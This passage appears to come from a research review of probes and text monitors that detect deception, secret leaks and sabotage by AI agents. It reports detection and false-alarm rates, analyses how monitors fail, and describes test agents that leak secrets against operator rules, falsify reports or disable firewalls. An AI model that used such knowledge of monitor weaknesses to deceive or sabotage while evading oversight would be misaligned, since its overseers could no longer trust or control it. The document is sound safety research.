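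Alarms on different turns are rarely independent. Gao notes that without independence, the false-alarm rate for the trajectory can lie anywhere between p and Kp, here 2% and 60%. The operator therefore has to measure this rate on whole harmless trajectories, and using many turns from only a few trajectories is not enough. One of Gao's tests, on agents that use websites, had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold. Gao's formula requires 29 even for a 10% limit, so the monitor had no usable threshold despite an AUROC of 0.874.

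*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* measured how much compounding occurs in practice. In its experiments, one agent holds a secret, such as a password for deploying software, that its operator has told it never to share. A second agent asks for the secret for up to 20 rounds, and the first often refuses several times before giving in. The first agent is breaking its operator's rule under pressure, which is different from deception or a harmful request from a user.

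The researcher set the probe's threshold to flag 5% of calls to the model in harmless control runs. In the test runs where Qwen3-32B faced pressure but kept the secret, the median run had 23 scored calls. If each call had an independent 5% chance of an alarm, 69% of runs that long would have at least one. The probe flagged 59% of these runs, so the clustering of alarms within runs reduced the problem only slightly. An operator who halted the agent at the first alarm would have stopped most of the runs in which it kept the secret.

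A stricter threshold flagged only 2 of these 51 runs, but it caught 10 of the 38 leaking runs by the time of the leak, down from 33. Even that result is optimistic, because the researcher chose the stricter threshold using the test runs. A threshold chosen using the training runs flagged 29% of the runs without a leak, instead of the intended 5%.

Another option is to flag a run only if the probe raises alarms on at least two different turns. If each turn has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, this lowers the false-alarm rate over 30 turns from 45% to 12%. The rule suits detecting sabotage that continues for many steps, but it could miss a secret leaked in a single call.

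### Before a call or during its reasoning

The same study compared probes that score a call at two different moments. The first probe reads the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. The second scores every token of the model's private reasoning and keeps the highest score, so it finishes before the public reply or tool call. The comparison used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. AUROC was calculated by comparing leaking calls only with other calls from the same scenario and round.

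| Probe | AUROC, development | AUROC, test | Leaking calls caught, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.91 | 0.82 | 8 of 26 |
| Maximum over the reasoning | 0.93 | 0.91 | 14 of 26 |
| Mean over the reasoning | 0.98 | not tested | not tested |

The maximum looks better than the last prompt token on the test runs, but with 26 leaking calls the difference could be chance. The maximum falsely flagged 2.4% of calls in runs without a leak, while the prompt probe flagged none. On leaking calls, most of the maximum's first alarms came at the first reasoning token, which suggests that much of the evidence was present before the model began to reason.

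The mean clearly beat the maximum on the development runs. The training probably favoured the mean, because every reasoning token took the label of its call and an equal share of the call's weight. As with Apollo's probe, this training does not reward a very high score on a single token. The researcher had committed to the maximum before collecting the test runs, so there is no test result for the mean.

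For Qwen3-32B, which ran without reasoning, the prompt probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the test runs. But the warning comes very late. On the development runs, AUROC was 0.96 for predicting whether the current call would leak, 0.75 for the next call, and 0.53 for whether the run would ever contain a leak. When the evidence appears at a single call, averaging over turns would dilute it, so the monitor needs to use something close to the maximum score, even though this causes more false alarms.

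The probe also seems to detect an approaching disclosure more than a broken rule. When Qwen3-32B shared the secret right after reading it, the score crossed the threshold at least 97% of the time, whether or not the operator allowed sharing. A word-count classifier trained on the same calls reached an AUROC of 0.96 on the test runs. Most of the probe's lead over an untrained text monitor, which scored 0.75, therefore came from training on labelled examples rather than from access to activations.

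Text monitors still scored well below the probe on gpt-oss-20b, even when they could read the reasoning. Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions, reached 0.60 on the development runs, and the small GPT-5-nano reached 0.36. The probe scored 0.93 on the same reasoning. Neither text monitor was trained on the task, so a stronger or trained one might do much better.

### One maximum for the whole trajectory

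*AgentDecept* scores a trajectory by the highest score of any token the agent wrote, across all turns. Its main probe is meant to detect falsification, meaning an explicit claim that the record of the run contradicts. On 332 trajectories from Gemini models, 37 of which contained falsification, the probe's AUROC was 0.979.

The thresholds come from neutral turns, while the detection rates count trajectories:

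| False-alarm target per neutral turn | Falsification caught | Any of three kinds of deception caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

The last column shows a detector that combines three probes, for falsification, concealment and evasive wording, and raises an alarm if any of them crosses its threshold. This column covers only two more deceptive trajectories than the falsification column, but the combined detector caught a smaller share than the falsification probe and had a lower AUROC, 0.943. Taking the highest of three probe scores gives harmless text more chances to trigger an alarm, which probably explains much of the drop.

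A 2% rate per turn would become 28% over 16 independent turns, but the AUROC rules out such a high rate on these trajectories. If a threshold catches a share d of the bad cases and flags a share f of the good ones, then

AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − d)

An AUROC of 0.979 limits f to about 5% at the 2% setting and about 3% at the 1% setting. Either the false alarms clustered in a few trajectories, or the neutral turns used to set the thresholds scored higher than the turns in the honest test trajectories. The published figures therefore don't show how many deceptive trajectories the probe would catch if an operator allowed false alarms on 1% of trajectories. Any such estimate would be rough, because there are only 37 positive cases.

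### Replaying a trajectory through another model

Gemini's weights are not public, so in this test the researchers ran the Gemini agents' finished transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and trained the probes on that model's activations. The probes therefore detect how GLM-4.7-Flash represents a transcript of another model's actions.

A second model can detect that a report contradicts an earlier tool error, because both are in the transcript, but it has no access to an intention or belief that the acting model never wrote down. Replay therefore removes the main advantage of probes over text monitors, leaving mostly their lower cost. It is still a reasonable way to test probes against the benchmark's labels, because a language model assigned those labels by comparing each report with the record of the run. High scores on them are no evidence that a probe could detect a lie that leaves no trace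 in the text.

Replaying a transcript through the same model that wrote it avoids this problem. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* does this for both its agents, whose weights are open. The researcher tested how well the replayed model predicted the agent's original replies. For Qwen3-32B, the actual token was among the five most likely 99.8% of the time.

### Training on contextual falsehoods

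Hollinsworth and colleagues train probes on other models' text but test them on the acting agent's own activations. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts, and most of the false statements are contextual falsehoods, which contradict something established earlier in the conversation. The labels depend only on the transcripts, so the same examples can be used to train probes for many models. About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets with an added follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain reasoning, and few resemble the work of a real agent.

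SHADE-Arena tests for sabotage in office-style work and BashArena in system administration, with hidden side tasks such as disabling a firewall or leaking passwords. After each step, the probes use the same kind of added question and yes-or-no contrast as the tests of false denials.

Pooling over the tokens of the added question and answer helped more for some agents than for others. On SHADE-Arena, the two probes that pool (covariance and transformer) each had an AUROC of 0.98 for Kimi K3, compared with 0.89 for the linear last-token probe and 0.94 for the neural network last-token probe. For the largest Qwen and Nemotron models, the AUROCs of all four probes were within 0.05 of each other.

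More training data helped every probe on each of the three largest models, although most gains from the last fourfold increase were 0.01 or less. Adding more kinds of falsehood without adding examples made little difference once the training set was large.

The question also changes how evidence combines across turns. "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" refers to everything the agent has done so far, so the model's attention gathers evidence from earlier steps. A single reading at the end of a run could then classify the whole trajectory, with only one chance of a false alarm. However, that reading would come too late to prevent damage. The researchers also report results only for individual steps.

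### Comparison with text monitors

The table shows the percentage of sabotage steps caught on BashArena at a 1% false-alarm rate per step. The text monitors are Claude Haiku 5.5 and a second copy of the agent's model.

| Agent | Covariance probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Agent's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73 | 35 | 42 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66 | 51 | no usable threshold |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 48 | 76 |

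AUROC shows little of this difference. For the Qwen agent, the probe's AUROC was 0.980 and Haiku's was 0.976, although the probe caught twice as many sabotage steps.

On SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text monitor 0.977. The paper concludes that the probes outperformed every text monitor, but on Kimi K3's runs GPT-6.1 Sol caught slightly more sabotage steps than the best probe at a 1% false-alarm rate. The comparison is also weak evidence about the strongest text monitors, because Anthropic's safety filter blocked Claude Opus 5.5 on about half of the Qwen agent's sabotage steps and 5% of the harmless ones. The researchers counted each block as an alarm, so no threshold could bring Opus's false-alarm rate down to 1%.

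None of these monitors could read the agent's reasoning or the instructions that contained the side task. Those instructions apparently remained in the agent's context when the probe read its activations, which gave the probe an advantage. Kimi K3's earlier reasoning also stayed in its context. A probe that detected only the instructions would not have done well, because more than half of the Qwen agent's negative steps on BashArena were taken in sabotage runs before the sabotage began.

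The study therefore leaves open whether probes beat a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. Cooney and colleagues found that such a monitor beat Apollo's averaging probe on a reasoning model. The tests of hidden goals by Hollinsworth and colleagues cannot settle the question either. The researchers kept only the lies that a reasoning monitor had flagged and the honest denials that it had not flagged, so that monitor would have scored perfectly.

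Keeping the agent's reasoning in the context did not reliably help the probes in the sabotage tests. It lowered AUROC by 0.13 to 0.17 on the small Nemotron-3 Nano and by 0.03 to 0.08 on the mid-sized Nemotron-3 Super, and changed it by less than 0.02 on Nemotron-3 Ultra. This may be because the training data contained little reasoning.

### False alarms on long honest runs

Hollinsworth and colleagues say that false positives may be a problem in realistic deployments. On BashArena's long runs, the general question about unrequested actions produced too many false positives, so they asked instead whether the agent had taken actions "towards a hidden side task". The new question raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 on the Qwen and Nemotron agents, but an operator may not know in advance which kind of misbehaviour to ask about. Honest system administration can also look like sabotage. Honest agents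 read or edited the firewall's list of permitted addresses in most runs, and some switched the firewall off while fixing a fault.

The 1% false-alarm rate applies to single steps, and the researchers set the threshold on the same steps they used for testing. If false alarms were independent and equally likely at every step, an honest run of average length would raise at least one alarm 39% of the time for Kimi K3, 54% for the Qwen agent and 64% for Nemotron-3 Ultra. These figures would be lower if false alarms clustered in certain runs, but the paper does not report how many honest runs raised an alarm.

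The chance of detection also grows over a trajectory. On BashArena, the Qwen agent's sabotage runs averaged 38 steps from the start of the sabotage, so a probe that misses one step has many more chances to detect it. Scoring whole runs instead of single steps would probably raise both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. An operator needs both rates to decide whether an alarm should stop the agent or only send the step to a reviewer.
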